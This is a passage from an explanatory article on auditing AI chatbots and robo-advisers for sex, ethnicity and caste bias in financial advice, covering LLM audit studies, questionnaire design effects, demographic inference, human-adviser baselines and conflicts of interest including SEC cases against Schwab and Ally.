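An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Gemini's detection limit for sex is derived from its confidence interval, and the other limits come from the researchers. A limit of 1.59 means the audit had a good chance of detecting only odds ratios above 1.59 or below 0.63 (1 / 1.59).

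The null results are weak evidence of equal treatment. ChatGPT's odds ratio for women, 1.11, was not significant, but its confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.48 includes Claude's odds ratio of 1.44. The audit therefore can't establish that the two models treat women differently. A separate test that compared the three models directly found no significant difference in how they used sex or ethnicity.

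The positive results have a different weakness, because the regression for each model counted the five answers about each client as separate observations, 5,000 in all. When Claude gives the same answer about Keisha Washington five times, the repeats add almost no evidence about how it treats women, so counting them separately makes a result look more certain than it is. In the worst case, the repeats add no information, and the right correction is to divide the test statistics by five. After Holm's correction, the p-value for Claude and sex then rises from 0.0002 to about 0.16, and the one for Gemini and ethnicity rises from 0.035 to about 0.78. The correct p-values lie somewhere between these extremes. The researchers did allow for the repeats in the test that compared the models with one another.

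The audit's conclusion changed when the researchers collected more answers per client. An earlier version of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, posted on May 14, used one answer per client. Its odds ratios were in the same direction as the later results, at 1.31 for women from Claude and between 0.55 and 0.64 for Gemini's three non-White groups. None was significant, and the researchers concluded that sex and ethnicity did not significantly influence the recommendations. Four weeks later, with four more answers for each of the same 1,000 clients, they reported both effects.

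They had also changed how they corrected for multiple tests. In May they applied Holm's method to all nine attributes together. In June they applied it separately to the financial attributes, the life-cycle attributes and the two protected ones. Both choices are defensible, but under the May rule the June p-value for Gemini and ethnicity would have been 0.052, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05, instead of 0.035. An auditor can avoid this problem by writing down the rule before collecting data.

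The test would have been stronger with matched pairs of clients and more than one name for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The 1,000 clients were drawn at random from 17,496, and a draw of that size contains only about 30 pairs who differ in nothing but sex, so the regression had to compare women with men who also differed from them in other ways. Because each combination of sex and ethnicity had a single name, the test could not distinguish a reaction to "Carlos Rodriguez" in particular from a reaction to Hispanic men in general.

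On this evidence, Claude probably recommends slightly more risk to women, though a new sample of clients could overturn that finding. The evidence that Gemini treats ethnic groups differently is weak. The evidence that the chatbots differ from each other is much stronger than the evidence for either of these effects.

### Letting the model invent the client's wealth

The Bond researchers told each model what the client earned and had to invest. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, left this information out. The dataset contains 31,734 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to one fixed request for financial advice. The invented clients vary in sex, age, education, employment and whether they live in a city or a village. One part of the dataset adds caste, and another adds one of 777 Indian districts. For each client, GPT-4o gave advice and estimated the client's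 wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it.

When only sex differed within a pair, GPT-4o assumed that the men started with 60.1% more total resources than the women. After the advice, the men had 46.8% more. In the part of the test that included caste, the gap after the advice was 49.4%.

Caste itself made a large difference. Indian officials group disadvantaged communities into Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, and most other people are in the General category. Based on the dataset's averages, GPT-4o gave clients from Other Backward Classes about 25% less in total resources after the advice than General clients, and clients from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes about 38% less. When the prompt did not mention caste, GPT-4o invented clients slightly richer than the General ones.

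Mahajan reports that adding the district cut the gap between men and women to 7.9%. But the dataset's table of averages shows that in the part with districts, men still end up with about 47% more than women. The smaller figure presumably comes from a different calculation, and it isn't safe to rely on without knowing which.

These percentages measure what GPT-4o assumes about people from a few words of description, not the effect of the advice on people's money. The clients are fictional, and the figures for their finances before and after the advice are invented. The total also adds a month's income to accumulated wealth, and may count savings twice if the model already included them in wealth.

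No true figures exist for imaginary people, so Mahajan checked the estimates in other ways. They rise with education and employment, as real incomes in India do. They also track outside measures of local prosperity, such as night-time lighting and digital payments, and their correlation with state GDP per person is above 0.8. This shows that GPT-4o has learned the real pattern of Indian inequality, including the gap between men and women. The gaps in the dataset are therefore partly accurate guesses about averages, so closer agreement with real data makes them weaker evidence of bias on their own.

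The wording of the advice is the better evidence. GPT-4o steered women more often towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, and men towards investing and starting businesses. A real client who mentions her sex and caste but not her savings could get beginner's advice based on an unstated assumption that she is poor. An auditor could test whether this assumption causes the difference by running the same profiles again with the clients' wealth stated. If the difference disappears, the remedy is to have the system collect information about a client's wealth before it gives advice.

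### Seven chatbots and three households

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) tested chatbots that ordinary people use, but with a much smaller sample. They wrote three prompts, one each about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and an investment portfolio, and gave them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Then they changed the race or sex of the person described. According to Quartz, they used the free versions and sent every prompt within one week in August 2025.

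The portfolio question described a 30-year-old with $300,000 to invest, a low tolerance for risk, an unemployed spouse and two children. DeepSeek recommended 30% in bonds for a household led by a White man or a White woman. For one led by an African American man, it recommended 75%, or $225,000 instead of $90,000. Meta AI showed the opposite racial pattern, recommending the most stock for the African American man and the most bonds for the White woman.

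The advice on emergency savings differed too. UGA Today's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, a summary published by the university where two of the researchers work, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger cash reserves to women and African Americans than to White men. Claude recommended $37,500 to everyone. Chatterjee suggests the advice may reflect an assumption that a minority man would take longer to find a new job. If so, it might be prudent for some recipients, but it would still rest on a guess about the individual.

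Sources disagree on how the chatbots answered the retirement question. UGA Today says that all seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year for every client, while Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some groups. White, in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, also says that two suggested 5%.

The main doubt about this study is how much of the difference between answers is random. If each chatbot answered each version of a prompt only once, as the two-step design suggests, the study did not measure how much its answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The Bond models, choosing from three fixed portfolios, changed their answer at least once for 8 to 17% of the clients, and free-form answers probably vary more. DeepSeek's 45-point jump is larger than most random variation, so it is worth testing with a few hundred pairs. The smaller differences may be random. The study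 also included no African American woman among its households, so it could not show whether the effects of race and sex combine.

The chatbots differed so widely that comparing them needs less statistical support. White reports that they recommended anywhere from 15% to 40% in stocks for the same cautious client, and that Gemini declined to answer and suggested consulting a professional. The Bond prompt forbade that response, so the Bond researchers could not have observed it.

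### Why the results disagree

In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 invented investors and also found no evidence of gender discrimination. If the 64 profiles formed pairs that differed only in gender, each model was tested on 32 pairs. With σ at 10 points, a test with 32 pairs could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more in any one model. Pooling the models makes smaller gaps detectable, but it helps less than their number suggests if they tend to make the same choices.

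| Study | How the prompt showed sex | Form of answer | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foltyn and Olsson | The word "man" or "woman" | Share in equity funds | 1.8 points less |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | "I am a man" or "I am a woman" | Share in stocks | Less stock |
| *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* | First name | One of three portfolios | More risk from Claude, no detectable effect from the others |
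| Fieberg and colleagues | Part of the investor's profile | Full portfolio | No evidence of a gap |
| Cude and colleagues | Description of the household's lead | Free text | Fewer stocks from Meta AI, the same advice from some others |

The amount of detail in the prompt probably explains much of this. The Bond prompt stated the client's risk tolerance, horizon, goal and income, so a model had little to guess. Foltyn and Olsson varied the detail and found that more information about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it. Choukhmane and colleagues added their sentence about gender to the 83% of real people's prompts that did not already reveal the writer's sex. People leave out a lot in such prompts, so the gender label can affect the advice more. Men and women also write different prompts, which is a separate cause of unequal advice and needs a separate test.

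The form of the answer also matters. If a model recommends 1.8 percentage points more in bonds for women, the full difference shows when the prompt asks for a percentage. When the model must choose between 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks, the difference shows only for clients who are already close to the border between two options. If clients were spread evenly between the options, a 1.8-point shift on a 30-point step would move about 6% of them to a different portfolio. The share was probably lower in the Bond audit, because the stated risk tolerance often settled the answer on its own and a first name is a weaker cue than the word "woman".

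Extra detail and coarse answers can shrink a gap to nothing but can't reverse it, so neither explains why Claude recommended more risk to women. The Bond researchers suggest that companies may have trained their models differently in how to handle sex and ethnicity, and a company that trained hard against the stereotype of the cautious woman might overcorrect. The data don't test this idea. The result could also be due to chance, given how the regression counted the repeats. A paired test of the same Claude version, with the prompt stating the client's sex outright and asking for a percentage, would have done much to distinguish the two explanations.

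GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were their makers' top available models in May 2026, but by December OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2, Google to Gemini 4, and Anthropic to Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Mahajan used GPT-4o and Choukhmane and colleagues used GPT-5.2, both older still, as are the free chatbots of August 2025. Foltyn and Olsson published in February 2026, so their 33 models predate all of the current ones. The gap they found persisted from one generation to the next, which is the best reason to expect some of it in the newest models. Testing for it takes about 484 queries per model, plus some repeats, which a program can send in an afternoon.

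## Testing with real clients' answers, questions and records

Matched-profile tests use pairs of invented clients who give the model the same answers. A robo-adviser that never uses a client's sex automatically passes such a test for sex bias. But two real people with the same savings and tolerance for loss may respond differently. One may read a question differently, type a vaguer prompt, or accept an expensive fund that the other turns down. To catch these differences, an auditor has to examine the questions a service asks, the prompts people write and the records of what clients ended up with.

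### The order of the answers

Faults in a robo-adviser's questions carry over into the portfolio. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one such fault, people's tendency to pick options near the top of a list, which psychologists have known about for decades.

The first survey, in autumn 2020, covered 3,146 members of an American investors' association, most of them men over 60 with more than 20 years' experience. One question was how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year. The largest loss listed was 40%, which 28% of people chose when the list of answers began with 10% and 39% chose when it began with 40%. The order of the answers shifted responses to nine of the ten questions about preferences and expectations, but made no detectable difference to six of the seven factual questions,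 such as age and education.

These investors had nothing at stake, so the researchers then ran a trial, whose design they had registered publicly in advance, with a Chinese robo-adviser that has about 150,000 clients. The service scores clients from 18 to 89 by adding up points from 11 questions about matters such as income, debts, experience and tolerance for loss. Clients need 69 to reach the top category, C5, which is normally required to buy the riskiest products. Clients with even account numbers saw the most cautious answer to each question first, and those with odd numbers saw the boldest first.

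By April 2025, 7,141 clients had taken part. Putting the boldest answers first raised the average score by 3.35 points and the share of clients in C5 from 48% to 57%. The average score was 67, just below the cut-off, so a few points moved many people. The number in the lowest category fell from 161 to 78. The service caps the score of anyone who prefers a 4% return with no losses, so that answer alone can put a client in the lowest category. The cautious-first version listed it at the top. Among 3,142 clients who joined after the trial, those with odd and even account numbers had similar scores, so the account numbers did not cause the difference.

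The order also seems to have changed what people bought. Among the 1,746 clients who bought portfolios that the service manages, those who saw the boldest answers first put 3,280 yuan more into its most aggressive strategy, about 12% of the average purchase. Clients shown that order were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy a managed portfolio at all. The researchers suspect that inflated risk profiles steered some people to strategies they found too risky, so they bought nothing. The 3,280 yuan difference has two weaknesses that the effect on risk profiles does not. It is only just statistically significant, and it compares buyers with buyers, although the order of the answers had changed who bought.

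The researchers expect a larger effect in the United States, where robo-advisers usually invest a client's money automatically once the questionnaire is complete. That is plausible, but they have not tested it.

Their conference slides, also titled *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (2026), report that men were 17 percentage points more likely to be placed in C5 than women of the same age with similar holdings. Reversing the answers, a change people would probably not notice, made people 9 points more likely to be placed in C5, about half the difference between men and women.

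A fairness auditor would also ask whether the order moves women's answers more than men's. To detect a 9-point shift overall, the auditor needs about 480 clients for each version of the questionnaire, or 960 in total. Detecting a 9-point difference between women's shift and men's takes about 960 women and 960 men for each version, or more than 3,800 clients in total. A large robo-adviser can reach that number within months, but a small one may have to settle for the overall test.

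Randomising the order of answers for each client would make the average across all clients more accurate, but each client's profile would still be wrong in one direction or the other. Yan and colleagues suggest asking two questions about risk tolerance, one with the boldest answer first and one with it last, and averaging the two answers.

### Whether a question means the same thing to everyone

A question can also work differently for different groups. Suppose a questionnaire asks clients to rate their knowledge of investing and gives more points for "good" than for "fair". If women choose "fair" more often than men who know as much, they will score lower on average and get more cautious portfolios, even though the formula is the same for everyone.

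Exam boards face the same problem, and their method, a test for differential item functioning, also works for risk questions. For each question, the auditor totals each client's points on all the other questions, then compares men and women with the same total. Suppose that, among clients with 50 points on the other questions, 60% of the men and 45% of the women say they would keep their shares after a 20% fall. The odds are 1.5 for men and 0.82 for women, an odds ratio of about 1.8. If the ratio is similar among clients with 40 and 60 points, the question is probably lowering women's scores for some reason other than their risk tolerance. The Mantel-Haenszel test combines the ratios from all the point totals into one result. The auditor can then drop the question, rescale the remaining points and count how many women change category.

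The test compares people with equal totals, so it wouldn't flag a question just because fewer women had high totals, as could happen if women's average risk tolerance really were lower.

But the test can't detect a fault that all the questions share. If every question understates women's risk tolerance by the same amount, men and women with equal totals will answer each one alike. To catch this, the auditor needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as the simulated investment choices that Eyting and colleagues planned to use, or what clients did in the last crash. If women sold less often than men with the same risk profile and similar finances, the questionnaire probably understates women's tolerance.

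Points for experience need particular care because someone who has never invested scores lower even if she could accept the same losses as an experienced investor. Inexperience may be a fair reason to explain more to her or to keep her out of complicated products, but it is weak evidence of how much loss she can bear. If one group has had less chance to invest, these points will keep its members in cautious portfolios.

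### What clients ask and how the model answers

With a chatbot adviser, clients write the questions themselves. For their lifetime simulations, Choukhmane and colleagues recruited 1,000 American adults online and kept the responses of 952, after screening out text that seemed AI-generated and answers too vague to use. Each person wrote one prompt describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the next year, and one asking how to invest. The prompts were short. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

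The simulation follows 1,000 people from the age of 22 until they die, at 90 at the latest, and repeats the same steps for each year. In the researchers' example, a simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 and has $24,380 in savings. The program randomly picks a set of prompts from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, in this case a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. It replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 gives advice in up to 200 words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the advice into amounts. In this case, the amounts were $44,378 for spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for safer savings. The program then draws a pay rise and market returns at random, and picks a new set of prompts for age 27.

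The researchers ran the simulation once with only men's prompts and once with only women's, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same. Women's prompts led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60, although the two groups saved almost the same amounts. The gap came mainly from the advice on stocks, which recommended a share 2.94 percentage points lower for women on average. The standard error in the March 2026 version of the study by Choukhmane and colleagues implies that the true wealth gap could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

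Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at 60, mostly because the model advised them to save less. An audit of protected characteristics alone would miss this larger gap.

The comparison of men's and women's prompts cannot show how much of the gap comes from the model's treatment of women. The experiment with gender labels can, because each prompt was equally likely to carry "I am a man" or "I am a woman", whoever wrote it. The researchers estimated this regression:

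Y = β_D × FemaleAuthor + β_S × FemaleLabel + δ + ε

Y is the change that the model recommends over one year in the share of a person's wealth held in diversified stock funds. FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the prompt and 0 if a man did. FemaleLabel is 1 if the added sentence is "I am a woman" and 0 otherwise. δ gives each band of age, income and employment its own baseline, so the regression compares people in similar circumstances, and ε covers everything else. β_D, which the researchers call demand, measures how the advice differs between prompts written by women and by men when the label is the same. β_S, which they call supply, measures how the label changes the advice when the rest of the prompt is identical.

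The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for β_D and −0.54 for β_S, each with a standard error of 0.15. The table shows the combined effect for each pairing of prompt and label, relative to a man's prompt with a man's label.

| Change in recommended stock funds (percentage points) | Label: "I am a man" | Label: "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the prompt | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman wrote the prompt | −0.96 | −1.50 |

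The split of two-thirds and one-third comes from 0.96 and 0.54 out of 1.50. The March version had 0.92 and 0.54 out of 1.46, so the revision barely changed the result.

The estimate for the label is more reliable than the estimate for the author, because the program assigned the labels at random. The estimate for the author includes every difference between men's and women's prompts. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt, savings certificates and credit unions. If a woman mentions credit-card debt, a good adviser tells her to pay it off before she buys stocks. The simulation applies that advice to someone who has no debt and cannot borrow, so it may count sensible caution as lost wealth. Part of the 0.96 points, and of the 4.1%, could come from good advice to the women who wrote the prompts.

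The split also applies only to a single year's advice. The March version used it to explain the gap in retirement wealth. The current version warns that the two can't be compared directly, because wealth accumulates over decades and the experiment measures the reaction to a label that people did not write themselves. The regression assumes that the label has the same effect on men's prompts as on women's. An auditor could check this by adding a third term, FemaleAuthor × FemaleLabel.

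The result for saving is much less precise. The woman's label lowered the recommended saving rate by 1.76 percentage points of income, with a standard error of 1.64. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a test with that standard error could reliably detect only effects of 4.6 points or more (2.80 × 1.64), so the result is weak evidence that the model gives both sexes the same advice on saving.

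The researchers repeated the experiment with race. The label "I am Black" changed the recommended share of stock funds by 0.03 percentage points compared with "I am White", and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one for women. "I am Asian" lowered the share by 0.16 points, which could easily be chance. They warn that AI companies train their models to ignore explicit statements of race, and that a name or dialect might still change the advice. What people wrote did affect the advice. Black respondents' prompts led to 0.66 points more in stock funds than White respondents' prompts, and Asian respondents' prompts led to 0.65 points less.

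The researchers also measured how much the advice varies by chance. When they sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Chance alone would therefore give the difference between two single answers a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.5 × √2). That is close to the 10 points assumed earlier to calculate how many matched pairs a test needs, so 242 pairs is a realistic minimum for free-form advice.

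A firm that runs its own chatbot can repeat this test on its logs by sampling real prompts, removing those that reveal the trait, adding labels to the rest at random and running the same regression. Unlike a survey that collects one message per person, logs include clients' answers to follow-up questions. Asking every client about debts, savings and tolerance for loss might shrink the part of the gap that comes from what people leave out. The researchers found that a structured prompt with full financial details produced better advice on spending after a job loss, but they did not report whether it narrowed the gap between men and women.

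### Comparing client records

To find out what real clients paid, the auditor needs the firm's records of what it recommended, what the client bought, and every fee and discount. Tests with simulated clients cannot reveal this.

Bucher-Koenen and colleagues studied the minutes of 27,000 meetings at a German bank. Men were more likely than women to get a rebate on sales fees and less likely to be recommended the bank's own expensive multi-asset funds. In a 2021 draft, the researchers reported that the funds recommended to women cost more even after they adjusted for risk, and that women got fewer rebates on the same fund.

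The comparison within one fund is especially useful because a difference in taste for risk cannot explain why two people pay different prices for the same fund. Haggling might explain some of the difference, since the bank's female clients were less sensitive to price in the researchers' surveys. In the draft, women with more financial aptitude were also more likely to turn down the adviser's recommendation, which was not true of men. This suggests that advisers misjudged these women. The pattern is visible only because the bank recorded the recommendations that clients refused as well as its completed sales.

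Small differences in cost can do more harm than differences in the share of money held in stocks. If an adviser steers a woman to a fund that costs half a percentage point more each year than the fund a man gets, over 40 years she loses 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, of what a lump sum would have grown to. The 1.8-point gap in stock share that Foltyn and Olsson found costs about 2.8% over the same period.

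The auditor also has to decide which facts to hold constant. Comparing men and women with the same risk profile is the right way to test the step from profile to portfolio. But this comparison treats the profile as a fact about the client, so it hides the fault if the questionnaire gives women profiles that are too low. The audit should therefore report the gap twice, once among clients with the same risk profile and once among clients with the same income, savings and time horizon, whatever their profile. If the gap appears only in the second comparison, the auditor should look at the questionnaire.

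### When the firm does not know a client's sex or ethnicity

A firm can often find a client's sex on identity documents, but many firms hold no record of ethnicity. An auditor can estimate either one when it is missing. First names are a fairly good guide to sex, except for names that both sexes use. To estimate ethnicity, American regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a client's surname and address.

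Suppose, leaving other groups aside, that 40% of Americans with a client's surname are Black and 60% are White. The odds that she is Black are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Suppose also that four of every 100,000 Black Americans and one of every 100,000 White Americans live in her neighbourhood. Living there is four times as likely for a Black person, so the odds rise to 2.67, a probability of 73%. An auditor who assigns each client to the more likely group would label her Black, and would be wrong for 27% of clients with her surname and neighbourhood.

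Errors in labeling clients' groups usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. It puts A clients 60% in stocks on average and B clients 54%, a gap of 6 points. The auditor's method labels 80% of each group correctly.

| Auditor's label | Truly A | Truly B | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 20 | 59.8% |
| B | 180 | 80 | 58.2% |

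The measured gap is only 1.7 points. Most of the clients labelled B are really A, because 20% of a large group outnumbers 80% of a small one. In general, if errors have nothing to do with the advice,

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of clients labelled A who truly belong to A, and b is the same for B. Here a is 0.973 and b is 0.308, so the audit sees 28% of the true gap. It also needs about six times as many clients to detect the gap as it would if it knew everyone's group.

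If the auditor knows a and b, dividing 1.7 by 0.28 recovers the true gap of 6 points. But the correction can be badly wrong when labelling errors are linked to the advice, as errors from address-based methods often are. Suppose the method labels people B when they live in poorer neighbourhoods, where clients of both groups hold less in stocks. The 80 B clients it finds hold an average of 52% in stocks and the 20 it misses hold 62%, while the 180 A clients it mislabels hold 55% and the other 720 hold 61.25%. The true averages are still 60% for A and 54% for B, but the measured gap is now 7.2 points, and the correction would raise it to nearly 26.

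Using each client's probability of belonging to an ethnic group instead of a yes-or-no label wastes less information, but it doesn't solve this problem. A better check is to ask a random sample of clients to state their ethnicity voluntarily. Even a few hundred answers would show roughly how often the method is wrong, and whether the people it gets wrong hold different portfolios from the rest. Some clients will refuse, and the sample will be biased too if they differ from those who answer. An audit that relies on inferred ethnicity should give its result as a range.

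### Human advisers as a baseline

Knowing how human advisers treat similar clients makes it easier to judge a gap in a model's advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some were chasing recent high returns, and others already held a well-diversified mix of cheap funds. The advisers often encouraged the return-chasers, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even on clients who already had a good portfolio. *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, the Hong Kong study of undercover clients, reports that the 2012 study also found differences by sex, although it was not designed to test for them. Advisers encouraged women to hold more cash-like assets and discouraged them from buying actively managed or international funds. Steering women away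 from actively managed funds may have saved them money, the opposite of what happened at the German bank.

In the Hong Kong study, securities firms, which earn mainly from trading commissions, recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits. The figure was 25% at financial planning firms, which sell a wider range of products. The securities firms gave men and women equally poor advice, but the planning firms gave women worse advice than men. According to press reports of an earlier draft, planners gave undiversified advice to 37% of women (Fox Business, *Women get worse money advice from financial advisors than men*) and 14% of men (finews.asia, *Do Financial Advisors in Hong Kong Take Women as Fools?*). The average of the two is close to the 25% in the published study.

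The researchers attribute this to commissions and stereotypes. Securities firms earn so much from trades that they push individual shares on everyone. Planners attract clients who know less about finance, and they may expect the women among them to be less likely to notice bad advice. Ranking the two kinds of firm by fairness alone would put the securities firms first, even though their clients got worse advice on average.

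The main weakness of undercover visits is that they involve few people. finews.asia reported 32 actors, half of them women, so the comparison depends partly on how those 16 women and 16 men came across to advisers. Testing a chatbot with one name for each group has a similar problem, but actors can play several roles, and here the researchers assigned those roles at random.

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared human advisers with chatbots. In 2019 and 2020, 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe recommended one of seven portfolios, ordered from safest to riskiest, to each of ten invented wealthy clients. The researchers later gave the same cases to ChatGPT and Gemini. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. When the prompt included no information about a human adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

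Their estimates of the cost of this caution are inconsistent. In the summary, they estimate the loss at 1 to 7% of wealth after 20 years, but elsewhere they estimate that each step down the scale lowers returns by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, Gemini's 1.15 steps would cost the client roughly a fifth of their final wealth.

The average recommendation from human advisers is not the right answer either. Advisers who held more stocks themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios, so their choices partly reflected their own tastes. An auditor who treated every departure from the average as an error would favor models that copy those tastes.

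## Checking whether a model favours the firm over its clients

The tests described so far compare clients with one another, so they miss advice that costs every client the same amount and benefits the firm. To find it, an auditor has to compare what the firm earns from its advice with what the advice costs the client.

### How a conflict of interest gets into a model

The most direct route is the objective, the quantity that a model maximises. Suppose a robo-adviser gives each fund a score:

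score = r − k + λ × m

Here r is the fund's yearly return before costs, k is what the client pays, m is what the firm earns, and λ is the weight the developers gave to the firm's income. Ana, the beginner with $20,000, could hold either of two funds that track the same index and return 6% before costs. The firm's own fund charges 0.10%, all of which the firm keeps. An outside fund charges 0.04% and pays the firm nothing.

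With λ at 0, the outside fund scores higher, 5.96 to 5.90. With λ at 1, a dollar for the firm counts as much as a dollar for Ana, so the fee cancels out and the firm's own fund scores higher, 6.00 to 5.96. The firm's fund costs Ana $12 a year more, which she would probably never notice. Across 100,000 clients like her, that comes to $1.2 million a year.

Few developers would write the firm's income into a formula so openly. More often, the model uses a proxy for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American brokers and investment advisers, gave several examples in a proposed rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). One is a program that tells clients to "hold steady" when markets are volatile, but only after a certain amount of fee-earning money has left the firm. Another is a chatbot that solicits only people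 whom public data identify as heavy gamblers.

A conflict can also enter before the model calculates anything. If the firm lets the model choose only among the firm's own funds, even a model that maximises only the client's return will pick an expensive one. A manager may also fix part of the portfolio by hand, such as the share held in cash.

The last route is training data, as when a model learns from past clicks which notifications lead to trades. A model trained on past sales can also copy the salespeople's habits. The German bank's advisers steered women towards its own expensive funds, and a model trained on their sales could do the same without any revenue data.

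### Three tests

The auditor can start by listing what the firm and its sister companies earn from each output the model could produce. Charles Schwab, an American broker, charges no advisory fee for its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, so a list of advisory fees would be empty. But Charles Schwab's *Frequently Asked Questions* names four other sources of income: management fees on its own exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds that trade like shares), payments for servicing other companies' ETFs, income from clients' cash held at its bank, and payments from the trading venues that execute the ETF orders. Where possible portfolios earn the firm different amounts, the list shows which way the advice might lean.

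The next test compares the current model with a copy that has no information about the firm's income. The auditor runs a random sample of real client profiles through both and records how many clients get a different recommendation, and how much the switch changes their costs and the firm's earnings. In Ana's case, setting λ to 0 switches her to the outside fund, which saves her $12 a year and costs the firm $20. If none of 300 sampled clients gets a different recommendation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of all clients who would is below about 1% (3 / 300).

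Removing the revenue column may not be enough. If the model's inputs still include the company that runs each fund, it can favour the firm's own funds. A model trained on past sales has already learned this preference, so it needs retraining on data that don't reward selling.

A rerun also does not reveal a conflict in the list of permitted funds or in a number that a manager set by hand. In those cases, the auditor needs a neutral benchmark, such as the cheapest widely available fund that tracks the same index, or the portfolio that the firm's published method would produce if applied to all the client's money. The benchmark has to match the client's risk, because otherwise a firm can answer that its portfolio earns less because it is safer.

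### What "free" cash costs

Cash is a good case for a benchmark because the client sees no charge. A robo-adviser deposits part of the portfolio at an affiliated bank, which pays the client some interest, lends the money at a higher rate and keeps the difference.

Suppose Ana's risk profile calls for 60% in stocks. The benchmark portfolio holds 60% stocks, 37% bonds and 3% cash. The robo-adviser also gives her 60% in stocks, but only 10% in bonds and 30% in cash. Most of the risk comes from the stocks, so the two portfolios are about equally risky. Suppose bonds return 4% a year, a money-market fund outside the service pays 3%, the affiliated bank pays 1% and the bank earns 4% on the money. If c is the share in cash, b the return on bonds, m the money-market rate and s the rate the bank pays, Ana's yearly cost is

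(c − 3%) × (b − m) + c × (m − s)

The first part is the cost of holding cash in place of bonds, 27% × 1%, or $54 on $20,000. The second is the cost of a poor interest rate, 30% × 2%, or $120. Stock returns make no difference because both portfolios hold the same amount of stock.

| Account | Ana's cost a year | Firm's income a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% fee, 3% in cash | $50 | $50 |
| No fee, 30% in cash paying 1% | $174 | $180 |
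| No fee, 13% in cash paying 1% | $72 | $78 |
| No fee, 30% in cash paying 3% | $54 | $60 |
| No fee, 13% in cash paying 3% | $20 | $26 |

The account with no fee, which keeps 30% in cash paying 1%, costs Ana more than three times as much as the account with a fee. If stocks return 7%, she ends up with about $84,000 after 30 years, compared with $100,200 in the account with a fee.

The table also shows when a firm can fairly defend the arrangement. In InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios*, Schwab argued that a portfolio with plain cash and no management fee beats one with a cash substitute and a fee in nearly all scenarios. Under the table's assumptions, this is true if the bank pays the market rate and cash makes up less than 28% of the portfolio. If the bank pays 1%, cash must make up less than about 9%. An auditor should put the firm's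 actual rates into the formula, and repeat the calculation with a few years when bonds lost money, since cash did better than bonds in 2022.

### The cases against Schwab and Ally

The SEC has brought two cases over this use of cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients between March 2015 and November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, holding the cash would earn clients less for the same risk. The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*.

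Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, a $135 million penalty plus about $52 million in returned profits and interest. They also had to hire an independent consultant to review how they described and marketed the service. In Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022), the company neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations and pointed out that the order acknowledged it had addressed the matters years earlier.

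Schwab still funds the service through clients' cash. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program General Terms and Conditions* (2024) states that the cash deposit is mandatory, that the share in cash is in most cases higher than in similar strategies, and that Schwab has a conflict of interest in setting that share. Schwab now pays a money-market yield on the cash, which was 3.21% in June 2026, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*. This yield removes most of the larger cost in Ana's example, but the smaller cost, from holding more cash than the portfolio needs, remains.

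The Ally case is more useful to an auditor because the order describes exactly how the money moved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) concerns a no-fee robo-adviser account that kept 30% of every client's money in cash. Ally launched the account in September 2019, partly to attract novices, and until September 2022 recommended it by default to people opening a robo-adviser account. An unaffiliated clearing broker, a firm that holds clients' money and settles their trades, spread the cash among several banks, including Ally's own. The banks paid interest to the clearing broker, which passed part of it to Ally's brokerage arm as a rebate. Ally's bank also earned money by lending its share of the deposits.

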